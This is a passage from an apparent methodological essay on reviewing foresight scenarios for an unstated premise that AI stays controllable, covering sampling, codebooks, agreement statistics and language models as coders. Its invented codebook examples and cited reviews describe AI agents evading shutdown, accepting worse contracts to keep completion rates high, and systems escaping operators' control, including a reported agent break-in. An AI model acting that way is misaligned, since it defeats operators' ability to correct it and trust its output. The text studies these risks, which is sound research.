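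The best argument against this verdict is in the report's own annex. The Government Office for Science writes that no known method reliably aligns AI with its operators' intentions, and that investment in AI capabilities may be more than 100 times the investment in alignment research. It concludes that human-level capabilities will "likely precede robust alignment solutions". Yet in both scenarios with roughly human-level AI, the systems generally act as intended. Those are also the scenarios in which progress continues at its current rate, so departments may well treat them as the default. No scenario is devoted to human-level AI without reliable alignment, the future the Office considers likely.

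The conflict is smaller than it looks, because systems can "generally" behave well before anyone has a robust solution. The office also expects the real future to combine elements of several scenarios. A department that wants to prepare for the missing scenario can take the agents from "Augmented Growth" and suppose that some of them evade shutdown, as AI systems do in "Open Frontier".

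## Reviewing many scenario sets at once

A close reading can show what one document assumes, but not how common that assumption is. Finding out whether most foresight documents assume AI will stay controllable requires a systematic content review, in which several people apply the same written rules to a defined group of documents. At half a day per document, two reviewers who each read 40 documents need about 40 working days in total.

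### The question and the population

The review question should specify which documents it covers and what coders will look for in them. One that does is "Of the foresight documents that governments, international bodies and consultancies published in English between January 2024 and June 2026, and that include AI in at least one scenario, what share shows each of four cues?" By contrast, "Do foresight documents ignore loss of control?" specifies neither. A cue only makes it more likely that a document depends on the controllability premise, so reviewers can then apply the slower dependence test to a random subset.

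In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied which AI risks companies publicly acknowledge. They chose the companies before looking for documents, taking the 100 largest in the world by market value and a random 100 from the next 900. A reviewer of scenarios can sample publishers in a similar way, by listing every government, international body and large consultancy in scope, drawing a sample, and searching for scenarios from each publisher in it. Publishers with no scenarios stay in the records so others can see where the search found nothing.

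Collecting only the best-known documents can badly distort the result. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. For the largest 1,000, Saeri and colleagues estimate 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 54% to 70%. Studying only the 100 largest would have roughly halved the figure. Among scenarios, the ones best known to people who worry about AI are probably those that discuss control, so a collection built from their recommendations would make the assumption that AI will stay controllable look rarer than it is.

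Using a ready-made database saves work, but the review will have the same gaps as the database. Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, drew on the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, which is a sensible place to find national strategies but wouldn't cover documents from consultancies. They also describe their sample as "15-20" strategies, but a review that reports shares of its sample has to give the exact number.

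### Finding reports that no index covers

*Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviews 59 academic papers. A review of academic papers can start from indexes of journals and conferences. No such index covers reports from ministries and consultancies, so the reviewer has to search each publisher's website separately, using the same terms each time.

Saeri and colleagues first tested their search terms on documents they already knew to be relevant, taken from ten dissimilar companies. They scored each set of terms on sensitivity, the share of the known documents it found, and precision, the share of its results that were relevant. They gave priority to sensitivity because a person can discard an irrelevant result but can't recover a document the search missed. They also fetched every company's annual report by hand and used AI agents to look beyond the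 main websites, which produced 15% of the final documents. They emailed 173 companies to ask what was missing, and 16 replied. In the end, almost 14,000 search results led to 539 documents.

Another approach is to start with a few known documents, follow their references and search for other work by prominent organisations. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) found 13 documents this way. The method suits that paper's purpose of collecting proposed measures against AI risks, but it is poor for estimating how common an omission is, because documents that cite each other tend to share concerns.

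Search terms should describe only the subject, such as "AI", "scenarios" and "2035". Adding "risk", "safety" or "alignment" would skew the results towards documents that discuss control.

Inclusion rules for the invented review might require a document to:

- be an official publication of the organisation, not a guest article or a press release;
- present at least two contrasting futures, since a single projection has no axes;
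- give AI a part in at least one of them;
- look at least three years ahead;
- be available in full, with a saved copy in case the page disappears.

Screening will turn up hard cases that nobody foresaw. Saeri and colleagues added rules during screening, such as one excluding technical documentation of individual AI models, and applied them to every company. Reviewers also need to log each exclusion and the reason for it.

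### Near-duplicates from one publisher

Some publishers release the same scenarios as a report, a summary and a web page, and these should count as one document. A series is harder to count. The World Economic Forum has published several sets of four futures built on two axes. Each set is a separate document on a different subject, but they come from the same organisation and probably share some of its habits.

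Suppose a review covers 40 documents, 12 of them in a series from one publisher. All 12 hold control fixed, as do 14 of the other 28. If reviewers count every document, 26 of 40 (65%) hold control fixed. If they count the series as one document, 15 of 29 (52%) do. The first figure describes what a reader will come across, and the second is closer to how publishers behave. Reviewers can report both, as long as they chose the main one before seeing the results.

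Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, studied the annual reports of British companies. Their 2025 data contained 1,561 files from 884 companies, partly because companies filed the same report in two formats. Counting files instead of companies made little difference that year, when 41.2% of files and 41.6% of companies mentioned AI as a risk. In the incomplete data for 2026, the figures were 66.4% of files and 72.0% of companies.

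### The unit and the codebook

Coders can judge a passage, a scenario or a whole document. Passages are the easiest to check, but the question is about whole documents, and scenarios matter because control can vary in one part of a set and stay fixed in another. The invented review therefore collects passages, judges two cues for each scenario and two for the whole document, and counts a scenario cue for a document only if every scenario shows it. Percentages should be calculated over documents, because 40 documents with five scenarios each are not 200 independent pieces of evidence.

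The codebook turns each cue into a rule. These four entries use invented cases, and "present" always means that the cue is present:

**Control does not vary** (whole document)

- *Definition:* The scenarios do not differ in whether AI follows its operators' intentions or in whether people can correct it. Judge the text, not the names of the axes.
- *Positive case:* Four scenarios vary trade policy and the adoption of AI, and agents do as they are told in all four.
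- *Negative case:* In one scenario agents evade shutdown, and in the others they accept it.
- *Borderline case:* Adoption is slow in two scenarios because of "safety concerns", which the text does not explain. Code as present, and copy out the phrase.

**AI never departs from its instructions** (each scenario)

- *Definition:* No sentence describes AI doing, or possibly doing, something against its instructions or its operator's intentions. A plain error in an assigned task is not a departure.
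- *Positive case:* "Agents negotiate freight contracts overnight, and managers sign them in the morning."
- *Negative case:* "Some agents accepted worse contracts to keep their completion rates high."
- *Borderline case:* "Agents never exceed their mandates." Code as absent, with a note, because the author has considered the possibility.

**No harm goes beyond neglected supervision** (each scenario)

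- *Definition:* No harm is above step three on the five-step scale. Either the AI did what somebody wanted or more careful people would have prevented the harm.
- *Positive case:* Fraudsters clone voices, and a hospital installs a triage system without testing it.
- *Negative case:* Engineers watch every reading, but the agents trade electricity too fast for anyone to stop a blackout.
- *Borderline case:* "Outages become more common", with no cause given. Ignore this harm. If no harm in the scenario has a cause, code "cannot tell".

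**No advice would help against a misbehaving system** (whole document)

- *Definition:* No recommendation would reduce the damage if operators were diligent and the AI misbehaved anyway.
- *Positive case:* The document recommends staff training, tougher penalties for fraud and faster procurement.
- *Negative case:* It recommends keeping enough staff to run the service by hand.
- *Borderline case:* It recommends "robust AI governance". Code as present unless the text says what the governance would do.

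The last rule sets a threshold for how much a document has to say, so that coders don't each set their own. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses a three-point scale to score how well a law or standard covers a subject, and "good coverage" requires clear, specific references and several sentences of description. This review's threshold is lower because one specific sentence about running the service by hand would change the answer.

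Each of the four cues is something a document leaves out. A coder can rule out a cue after finding one passage that includes the item, but must read the whole document before recording the cue as present. A coder who skims will therefore record too many cues, and the review will overstate how many documents appear to assume control.

### The pilot and the two coders

Reviewers pilot the codebook on documents outside the sample, and five to ten are usually enough to reveal the worst ambiguities. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which turned policy texts into rules that a computer can apply, had its raters complete 30 practice items and rewrote the instructions wherever agreement was low. After the pilot, the reviewers finalize the codebook and start again. If they change a rule later, they have to recheck the documents they have already coded.

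Two people then code every document independently. *Executable Governance for AI* also guarded against drift, the gradual change in how a coder applies a rule, by hiding items with known answers among the ordinary ones and monitoring how well raters did on them. These items made up about 5% of the total.

The reviewers calculate agreement from the original codes, before anyone resolves the differences. The two coders can then compare passages. Often one has found a sentence that the other missed, which settles the disagreement. If they read the same sentence differently, a third person decides and writes down why. The published data should keep both original codes next to the final one.

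Coders who know what the reviewer expects to find may lean that way in borderline cases. If both do, they will agree closely even when they are wrong. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, found something similar among three trained people who sorted teachers' messages to an AI system into 72 categories. The coders agreed fairly well on which messages were about planning an entire lesson, but an independent expert, who did not know who had chosen which codes, thought they had applied that category too narrowly. The study used only one expert for this, and another might have sided with the coders.

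It's hard to hide the hypothesis from coders who have read a codebook like this one, but some precautions still help. The coders can be people who did not design the review and who, ideally, disagree with one another about whether AI will stay controllable. The form can mix the four cues with unrelated questions, such as whether the scenarios mention energy prices. Publishers' names can also be removed so that coders don't judge a document by its publisher's reputation.

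### Agreement beyond chance

Two coders who answered at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the share of documents on which the coders agree. *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each gave the same number of "present" answers as before but scattered them at random. If the first coder says "present" for a share *a* of the documents and the second for a share *b*, then

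*P*ₑ = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. With two coders, two possible answers and nothing missing, *D*ₒ is the share of documents on which they differ. To find *D*ₑ, pool all *n* answers, of which *n*₁ are "present" and *n*₀ are "absent":

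*D*ₑ = 2*n*₁*n*₀ / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

Alpha also works with more than two coders, with ratings on a scale, and with missing answers, which is useful if some answers are "cannot tell".

Here are two invented results for 40 documents. The first is for a common cue, such as control that does not vary, and the second is for a rare feature, such as openly stating the premise that AI will stay controllable.

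| | Common cue | Rare feature |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say "present" | 22 | 1 |
| Only the first coder does | 5 | 2 |
| Only the second coder does | 3 | 1 |
| Both say "absent" | 10 | 36 |
| Agreement | 80% | 92.5% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 54.4% | 88.25% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.57 | 0.37 |

For the common cue, the first coder says "present" 27 times out of 40 (0.675) and the second 25 times (0.625). Chance agreement is 0.675 × 0.625 + 0.325 × 0.375 = 0.544, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.544) / (1 − 0.544) = 0.56. For alpha, 52 of the 80 answers are "present" and 28 are "absent", so expected disagreement is 2 × 52 × 28 / (80 × 79) = 0.461 and alpha is 1 − 0.20 / 0.461 = 0.57.

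For the rare feature, the two reviewers' shares of "present" answers are 3 in 40 and 2 in 40. Chance agreement is 0.075 × 0.05 + 0.925 × 0.95 = 0.8825, and kappa is (0.925 − 0.8825) / (1 − 0.8825) = 0.36. The pooled answers are 5 "present" and 75 "absent", which gives an expected disagreement of 0.119 and an alpha of 1 − 0.075 / 0.119 = 0.37.

The coders agree more often about the rare cue than about the common one, but kappa is lower for the rare cue because kappa corrects for chance agreement. Almost every answer for the rare cue is "absent", so two coders who assigned their few "present" answers at random would still agree about 88% of the time. They would differ on an average of 4.7 documents, and the actual coders differ on 3, which is not much better. For the common cue, coders would differ on an average of 18.25 documents by chance, and the actual coders differ on 8.

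The low kappa is a good reason for caution, since the coders found the rare feature in four documents between them and agreed on only one. But a kappa based on so few cases is very unstable. It would have been 0.64 if the second coder had noticed one more of the first coder's finds, and −0.05 if the first coder had missed the one they agreed on.

One answer is to set a minimum number of cases. *r/ADHD* (2026), a study of forum posts about managing time, reported agreement for a theme only if most of the human coders had found it in at least three of 30 posts. Four of its 14 themes qualified. Another answer is to test the coders on a sample with extra positive cases, although the kappa from that sample won't apply to the real mix of documents. It's best to publish the four counts as well, because a reader can calculate any other measure from them.

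Krippendorff usually advises relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. Neither invented result is good enough by that standard, so the reviewers should return to the passages the coders coded differently.

### What a count of zero supports

Suppose that the reviewers draw 20 consultancy reports at random from a much larger number and find none in which AI resists correction. It would be wrong to conclude that consultancies never write such scenarios. If the true share is *p*, the chance of drawing 20 reports without one is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The largest share that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time solves

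(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

A sample of 20 documents with no cases is compatible with a true share of up to about 14%, the one-sided 95% bound. Dividing 3 by the number of documents gives a quick approximation, here 15%. To bring the bound below 5%, the reviewers would need 59 documents with no cases.

The calculation assumes a random sample, independent documents and coders who miss nothing. It gives no valid bound for reports picked by hand. If the coders would notice only 70% of real cases, the bound rises to about 20%. If ten of the 20 reports are near copies from one publisher, the sample is more like 11 documents and the bound is about 24%. The bound falls if the sample is a large part of the population. With 20 reports drawn from only 60, at most 6 of the 60 (10%) could contain such a scenario at the same level of confidence.

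### Language models as coders

A language model can read 40 reports in minutes, so reviewers will want to use one. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that models can match people on some codes and do much worse on others. Saeri and colleagues had GPT-5.2 decide whether passages from company documents acknowledged any AI risk, and compared its answers with people's on 500 passages. In *r/ADHD*, a model and three people coded the same 30 posts. Liu and colleagues gave 2,560 messages and the 72 categories to five models.

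| Material | Measure | Between people | Between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company documents, any AI risk | Kappa | 0.43–0.72 | 0.64–0.88 |
| Forum posts, challenges | Alpha | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Forum posts, strategies | Alpha | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Teachers' messages, 72 categories | Jaccard | 0.52 | 0.30 |

The Jaccard measure divides the number of codes that both coders chose by the number that at least one chose. It leaves out codes that neither chose, which would otherwise account for most of the agreement, since an average message had about two of the 72 codes. The rows use different measures, so figures can only be compared within a row.

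Simple questions about a text's content produce the best results. *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Borse, Subramaniam and Rebello, 2025) reports that, after the team tuned the instructions, two GPT models reached a kappa above 0.6 on three themes in recorded conversations and did less well on a fourth. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) reports 97–99% agreement for the best cheap models on 1,000 artificial social media posts. But three stronger models supplied the correct answers, and a post was included only if all three agreed on it. Borderline cases, which cause most of the trouble in a review of scenarios, were therefore unlikely to be included.

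Low agreement with people doesn't always mean the model is wrong. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, an expert compared 555 pairs of code sets, each with one set from a person and one from a model. When the expert had a clear preference, it was for the person's set 51.5% of the time. The choice of model mattered more, with the expert preferring Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders in 59% of such cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37%.

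When a model codes foresight documents, its most common error is applying a code to passages that don't fit it. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) reports that a model applied several codes more often than expected from its test results. Liu and colleagues found that models overused codes that depend on an unstated intention. In a foresight document, a model might count "Human oversight is maintained throughout" as a discussion of control, or mistake advice to align technology and talent strategies for a reference to AI alignment.

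A model can also misinterpret a category completely. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a pilot that compared five models with six people on six documents, then applied the chosen model to more than 950. "Governance failure" was one of the most covered risks in the results. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which continues the project, now says that the model interpreted the term too poorly for that finding to be usable. It also warns that the model overestimates coverage in texts that use governance language. The six-document pilot was too small to reveal these problems.

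Rare codes are a particular problem. Jaworski and Sutton tested a model on 474 passages from annual reports, and it wrongly labelled 40 of them as accounts of harm that AI had actually caused. The test set contained no real cases, so they couldn't use it to measure how many the model would miss. They then checked by hand every passage with that label in the full collection, and five described real incidents.

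The review has to record the model's version, instructions and settings, because together they make up the coder. Anyone who checks the model's work should enter their own codes first. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* notes that reading a model's reasons may bias a person towards its answer.

### Why an absence is harder to detect

When a model finds a mention of AI evading shutdown in a report, it can quote the sentence, and a person can check the quotation in a minute. To check that a report contains no such mention, a person has to read all of it.

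This is why few studies check for omissions. *Wording Matters* (2026) used AI agents to find rules in 694 policies on generative AI in education. A researcher checked 320 of the excerpts the agents found, but nobody checked for rules the agents had missed, because reading enough complete policies was impractical. Jaworski and Sutton do report that their model caught 97% of the passages that mention AI as a risk. But they tested it only on passages that had already passed a keyword filter, so a company's passages about "intelligent systems" might never have reached the model.

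*Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025) suggests how large such gaps can be. Two versions of a GPT-4o system searched interviews for relevant excerpts. One found 56% of the excerpts that people had chosen, the other found 29%, and 44% were found by neither. However, GPT-4o is an old model now, and people also disagree about which excerpts are relevant.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested the difficulty directly in *AbsenceBench*. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and computer code, gave 14 models both versions, and asked what was missing. The score combined how many missing lines a model found with how many of its answers were right, and the best average was 71%. Three of the models were also asked to find added lines. They scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code, and their scores were on average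 56.9% lower for deletions. The team suspects that a model's attention mechanism, which links the pieces of a text to one another, has nothing to link to where a line is missing. Putting a marker in each gap improved scores by 35.7% on average.

These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do much better. But these models had the complete original to compare with, while a foresight document has no complete version that shows what its authors could have written about control.

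The form can use the same idea as the gap markers, although nobody has tested this on foresight documents. It can have a space for each scenario with the instruction: "Copy the sentence that comes closest to describing AI acting against its operator's wishes, or write 'none'." Reviewers then search each scenario for a mention of loss of control instead of judging whether the whole document omits it.

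Searches still miss relevant passages, mostly in documents that mention control only briefly. If a model has an independent 80% chance of finding each relevant passage, it will miss a document's only one 20% of the time, but it will miss all three in another document less than 1% of the time. The Forum's warning about weakening control was half of one bullet point, and a model that missed it would have recorded the paper as not mentioning control.

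For these cues, the safest use of a model is to look for passages that the two coders missed. When both have coded a cue as present, the model searches the document for anything that contradicts their coding, and a person checks the passages it quotes. A false alarm takes a minute to check. If the model has to replace one of the coders, a person should read in full a random sample of the documents it coded as silent. Even if that person finds no mistakes in 20 documents, the error rate could still be as high as about 14%.

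### Publishing the coded passages

Other people can check a review only if they can see what the coders saw. Jaworski and Sutton published all 24,189 passages that their model labelled, along with the labels and the instructions to the model, but not the full annual reports. A review of scenarios can do the same with short extracts, page numbers and links to the original documents, if copyright allows.

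When a coder finds no qualifying passage to publish, the entry can instead list the chapters and annexes the coder read, the search terms used, and the passage that came closest, with the reason it didn't count. A reader who thinks "weakening control over AI agents" should have counted can then change that code and recalculate the result.

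## What existing reviews of AI scenarios show

Nobody seems to have published a systematic review that codes scenarios from governments, international bodies and consultancies for whether AI stays controllable. A search of preprints posted since June 2024 found none, but it did not cover journals or the websites of foresight organisations, so such a review may exist. Without one, there is no reliable figure for how common it is to assume that AI will stay controllable. Individual documents show that some foresight work relies on this assumption, but not that most does. For example, the largest gains in the World Economic Forum's jobs paper depend on the assumption, though the paper doesn't state it, while the UK government's scenarios for 2030 vary in whether AI stays under control.

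Several published reviews address related questions. They either collect scenarios without checking whether those scenarios assume AI will stay controllable, or examine loss of control in papers found by searching for risk.

### Scenarios in computing research

Barnett and colleagues wanted to know why computing researchers write scenarios and how far they involve people outside the field. They searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) for names of the method, such as "scenario building", "speculative design" and "what-if scenario". None of these terms refers to risk, so the search didn't favour papers about dangerous AI. It produced 555 records, and 59 papers met the team's criteria. AI was the main subject of 21 of them, all but one published in 2022 or later.

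The team recorded which technology each paper was about, who wrote and evaluated the scenarios, what the scenarios contained, and the paper's main goal:

| Main goal | Papers |
|---|---|
| Find out what users and other affected people need and value | 22 |
| Help marginalised groups imagine future technology | 12 |
| Prompt ethical reflection | 10 |
| Anticipate threats and risks | 10 |
| Explore how people perceive novel technologies | 5 |

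The team gave each paper only one main goal and put 10 of the 59 (17%) in the threats group. This doesn't mean the other 83% ignore danger, since papers with other goals can still describe many hazards. One paper in the ethics group, for example, used the dystopian television series *Black Mirror* to get computer science students to think about the effects of technology.

A paper about threats may not consider a failure of control either. Barnett and colleagues define this group as covering security exploits, malicious uses and other harms. Their examples include children's use of internet-connected devices, deceptive designs in augmented reality, and people who maliciously manipulate what others perceive in virtual reality. All of these could happen with technology that does exactly what its operators want, and the codes the team lists don't record whether it does.

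The sample also represents foresight documents poorly. Barnett and colleagues left out work published outside the ACM library, including futures studies, and they note that business scenarios mostly serve strategic planning. Many of the computing papers instead use scenarios to collect people's views. In 64% of them, people with no professional background in the technology helped to write or evaluate the scenarios. In one study, social housing tenants discussed their worries about smart home devices. Their reasons for mentioning control, or leaving it out, differ from those of a ministry planning its workforce for 2040.

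Still, the 21 AI papers would be a good place to start. The team has published its coding documents, so someone could add a code for controllability and find out within a week or two whether computing research assumes AI will stay controllable.

### Tacit assumptions in the opposite camp

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, also looked for unstated assumptions, but in papers that discuss AI as a threat to human existence. They searched two academic databases for AI together with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", and for phrases such as "rogue AI". This gave them 233 records. After removing 45 duplicates, they went through the abstracts of the remaining 188 and kept 110 papers. They dropped another 29 while reading, which left 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper, using a coding sheet based on three questions:

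- How does the paper define AI, and how does it connect AI with existential risk?
- How does it treat time, probability and plausibility?
- Which material, economic, institutional and social conditions does it discuss?

Bareis and colleagues found that many papers define AI by comparing it with people, often as a rival. A considerable proportion discuss consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, and these papers tend to assert, without showing how, that AI will acquire such traits. One paper predicts that AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality.

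Bareis and colleagues found that numerical estimates are very common. One paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Another suggests that progress in language agents could reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues object that such figures make speculation look objective, and this applies equally to the reassuring estimate.

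The third finding is that almost none of the papers discuss what AI development depends on, such as chips, data, investment and politics. In their scenarios, capabilities simply keep growing. The reviewers name a few exceptions, including a paper by Thorstad, who argues that physical limits and diminishing returns to research make runaway growth in machine intelligence doubtful.

This is the same kind of reading as looking for the controllability premise, applied to the opposite camp. An economist can take it for granted that AI will obey, and a philosopher writing about extinction can take it for granted that AI will become powerful enough to escape. Each may leave out the steps that would make the conclusion follow. Bareis and colleagues turn their findings into a list of questions for readers, and most of them have a counterpart for foresight documents. The left column below paraphrases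 some of theirs:

| If AI escapes control in the text | If AI obeys in the text |
|---|---|
| Does superhuman ability arrive simply because computing power grows? | Does reliable obedience arrive simply because products improve? |
| Does the author give AI human traits without evidence? | Does the author expect agents to be as loyal as good employees? |
| Do estimates of probability make a guess look precise? | Do productivity figures look precise when they depend on an untested condition? |
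| Does the text consider infrastructure, money and politics? | Does it say who supervises the AI, and with what staff, time and authority? |
| Does the author or organisation gain from attention to AI? | Does the publisher sell AI, or advice on installing it? |

A fair reader expects an explanation whether a document assumes AI will stay controllable or assumes it won't. Someone who wants the World Economic Forum to explain why agents would accept correction should also want a rogue AI scenario to explain how the system gets its resources. The UK government's "Take-Off" explains loss of control fairly well, since its AI doesn't need to be conscious and people in an arms race give it control of infrastructure.

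The same fairness applies to how reviewers word their findings. Bareis and colleagues call some omissions "strategic ignorance", which implies a motive. A philosopher who doesn't mention chip supplies and a consultancy that doesn't mention control deserve the same caution about their motives.

Bareis and colleagues report their findings in words such as "many" and "few", so readers can't tell from the article whether "a considerable proportion" means 25 papers or 60. They have published the list of papers, so others could do the counting, but they don't say how often the reviewers disagreed.

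They conclude that these futures are speculative worries rather than plausible developments that policymakers should put first. The findings support part of this. A paper's case for losing control is weak if it depends on AI becoming conscious and gives no reason to expect that. But control can fail without consciousness. The agents in the invented benefits office didn't need feelings or a fear of death to close claims unread. Many authors argued badly for the danger, but that doesn't make it implausible.

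Bengio and colleagues describe experts as divided on loss of control, but add that managing the risk could require substantial preparation despite the uncertainty.

Bareis and colleagues ran their search in September 2024, almost two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The 81 papers therefore predate a real case of agents acting against their operators' wishes, which authors can now discuss, though it isn't evidence for extinction. The reviewers also chose peer-reviewed articles because they expected better arguments there, while acknowledging that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. A defender of the existential risk camp could say that the review missed the camp's best work. Critics of the camp may be missing too, since the reviewers suspect that these critics mostly publish elsewhere.

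### Reviews that start from risk

Two other reviews list the risks that academic papers describe. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) covers threats to whole societies or economies. Three researchers screened the results of a search that found 1,781 documents, and the final review included 86. It sorts the risks into 13 categories and lists 50 sources of risk, such as opaque systems and unclear responsibility.

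One of the 13 categories is "Control", which covers AI acting against human interests because of misalignment, loss of control or "rogue AI". The other 12 include the economy, democracy, discrimination, the environment, security and the concentration of power. All of these harms can come from AI that does what its operators want, so a foresight document could have a chapter on each of the 12 and still assume that AI will stay controllable. Readers can use the list to check whether a risk chapter that seems complete also covers control.

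The taxonomy can't show how often papers discuss control, let alone how likely a loss of control is. The team describes the literature without judging whether the risks are plausible, an approach similar to the MIT repository's. The team based this first version on a rapid reading and planned a more thorough round of coding.

McLean, Read and colleagues (2021), in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, reviewed an older and smaller literature. They searched for terms such as "artificial general intelligence" with words such as "risk", "threat" and "accident", and included 16 journal articles. Eight were philosophical discussions, five used modelling, two examined existing legal and risk management standards, and one surveyed public perceptions. The risks in these articles include AGI removing itself from its owners' control, and AGI having or developing unsafe goals.

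McLean and colleagues state one of their premises, that somebody will create AGI. This is good practice, but because they assume it, their review is not evidence that AGI is coming. They also found that only three of the 16 articles specify what the AGI would do, such as work in particular professions or drive vehicles. The other 13 discuss AGI in general. A business scenario that does not specify how capable its AI is has the same gap.

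### RAND's survey of forecasting

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods of predicting when AGI will arrive. The researchers say it is not a systematic review. Most of the relevant literature is on blogs, discussion forums and prediction platforms, which academic indexes don't cover, so they relied on their own knowledge of the field to choose sources. Language models wrote most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. The errors they corrected included citations of papers that didn't exist.

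Despite the words "scenario analysis" in the title, the survey concentrates on quantitative methods such as expert surveys, prediction markets and the extrapolation of trends. It traces disagreement about timelines to three questions:

- Will larger versions of current AI systems be enough for AGI?
- How quickly will AI change the economy once it is capable enough?
- How fast will capabilities grow once AI helps with AI research?

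None of these three questions is about whether people can control AI. That isn't a sign of a hidden premise, because the date on which an AI system first matches human abilities doesn't depend on whether people can control it. But a planner who used the three questions as axes would get scenarios that vary the speed and spread of AI and keep the level of control the same. The planner could therefore end up assuming that AI stays controllable, even though the source didn't need that assumption.

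The survey's discussion of definitions also bears on the capability entry in a document record. Sarma and colleagues define AGI mainly by the work it can do. They point out that a system could meet an economic definition of AGI without pursuing goals of its own, the property that raises safety concerns. If a document says only that "AGI arrives in 2035," readers therefore can't tell what people would have to control. In exercises held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations differed dramatically depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

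Sarma and colleagues also give a good example of a stated premise. They write that their analysis largely assumes continued investment and improvement in AI, list what could end them, and say that long stagnation would shift attention from AGI timelines to innovation policy. A scenario author could treat the assumption that AI will stay controllable the same way, in a paragraph of similar length.

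They advise planners to choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, especially those that nobody has prepared for, instead of arguing over exact probabilities. They also warn against settling on comfortable futures that seem likely. By that standard, a ministry that relies on AI agents should plan for agents it can't correct, as long as it considers them possible, even if improbable.

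### The selection problem

The systemic risk taxonomy tested two search strategies and chose the one that returned a higher share of relevant papers, about 25% compared with 13%. Searching for papers about risk is sensible when the goal is to list risks, but the better a search is at finding such papers, the less its results resemble everything people write about the future of AI.

A review's search terms can greatly inflate the share of documents that appear to discuss AI escaping control. Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents about the future with AI discuss it. A search that requires a word such as "risk" or "catastrophic" finds 90 of those 100 and 30 of the other 900. Of the 120 documents found, 75% discuss AI escaping control, while the true share is 10%. Reviewers would have to read some of the 880 documents that the search didn't find to discover this, and few have a reason to do so.

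| Review | Where the reviewers looked | Search terms | What they recorded about control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues | One computing library, January 2015 to January 2025 | Names for scenario methods | No separate code |
| Bareis and colleagues | Two academic databases, September 2024 | AI with existential or catastrophic risk, or "rogue" and "uncontrollable" AI | Assumptions behind its loss |
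| *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* | Three academic databases, 2024 | AI with large-scale risks or harms, or "societal impact" | One category of 13 |
| McLean and colleagues | Three academic databases, August 2020 | AGI with risk, safety and related words | Among the main risks |
| Sarma and colleagues | Mostly blogs, forums and forecasting platforms | No systematic search | Not one of the three questions |

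Reviews that search academic databases also miss most scenarios from ministries and consultancies, because those databases don't index them. McLean and colleagues mention that the literature on AGI risk includes government white papers, but they excluded them to concentrate on peer-reviewed research.

Some collections include only scenarios in which people lose control of AI, so they can't show how common such scenarios are. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, for example, draws on scenarios from the literature that describe a loss of control concretely. In one of them, electricity companies gradually hand over the grid to AI systems that turn out to be pursuing the wrong target. The grid scenario does show that an author can write about an ordinary industry and still include AI that people can't correct.

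The selection problem affects sceptics as well. Bareis and colleagues found speculative and human-like portrayals of AI in papers about existential risk. This doesn't show that people who write about the future of AI generally think this way, or that everyone who worries about control does.

### Text analysis for large collections

Reviewers who want to cover hundreds of scenarios could use a program to sort them first. Alessandro Fergnani and Mike Jackson's *Extracting scenario archetypes* (2019) is a quantitative text analysis of documents about the future. A scenario archetype is a type of story that recurs in these documents, such as continued growth or collapse. Programs for this kind of analysis typically remove common words like "the", identify the words or topics that distinguish each text, and group texts that share them.

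If a program sorted 500 AI scenarios into groups, reviewers could sample from each group instead of reading only the famous ones. They could also check whether the controllability premise is more common in some types of story. It may well be more common in stories of growth, where the plot depends on AI working well, but that is a guess.

Grouping texts by their words can't replace reading them. "The agents accept every shutdown order" and "The agents evade every shutdown order" differ by one word, so a program may well group them together, although only the second describes a failure of control. A scenario that depends on obedient agents but never mentions obedience is even harder to classify. It contains no distinctive word to count, so the program would probably group it with other stories about productivity or jobs.
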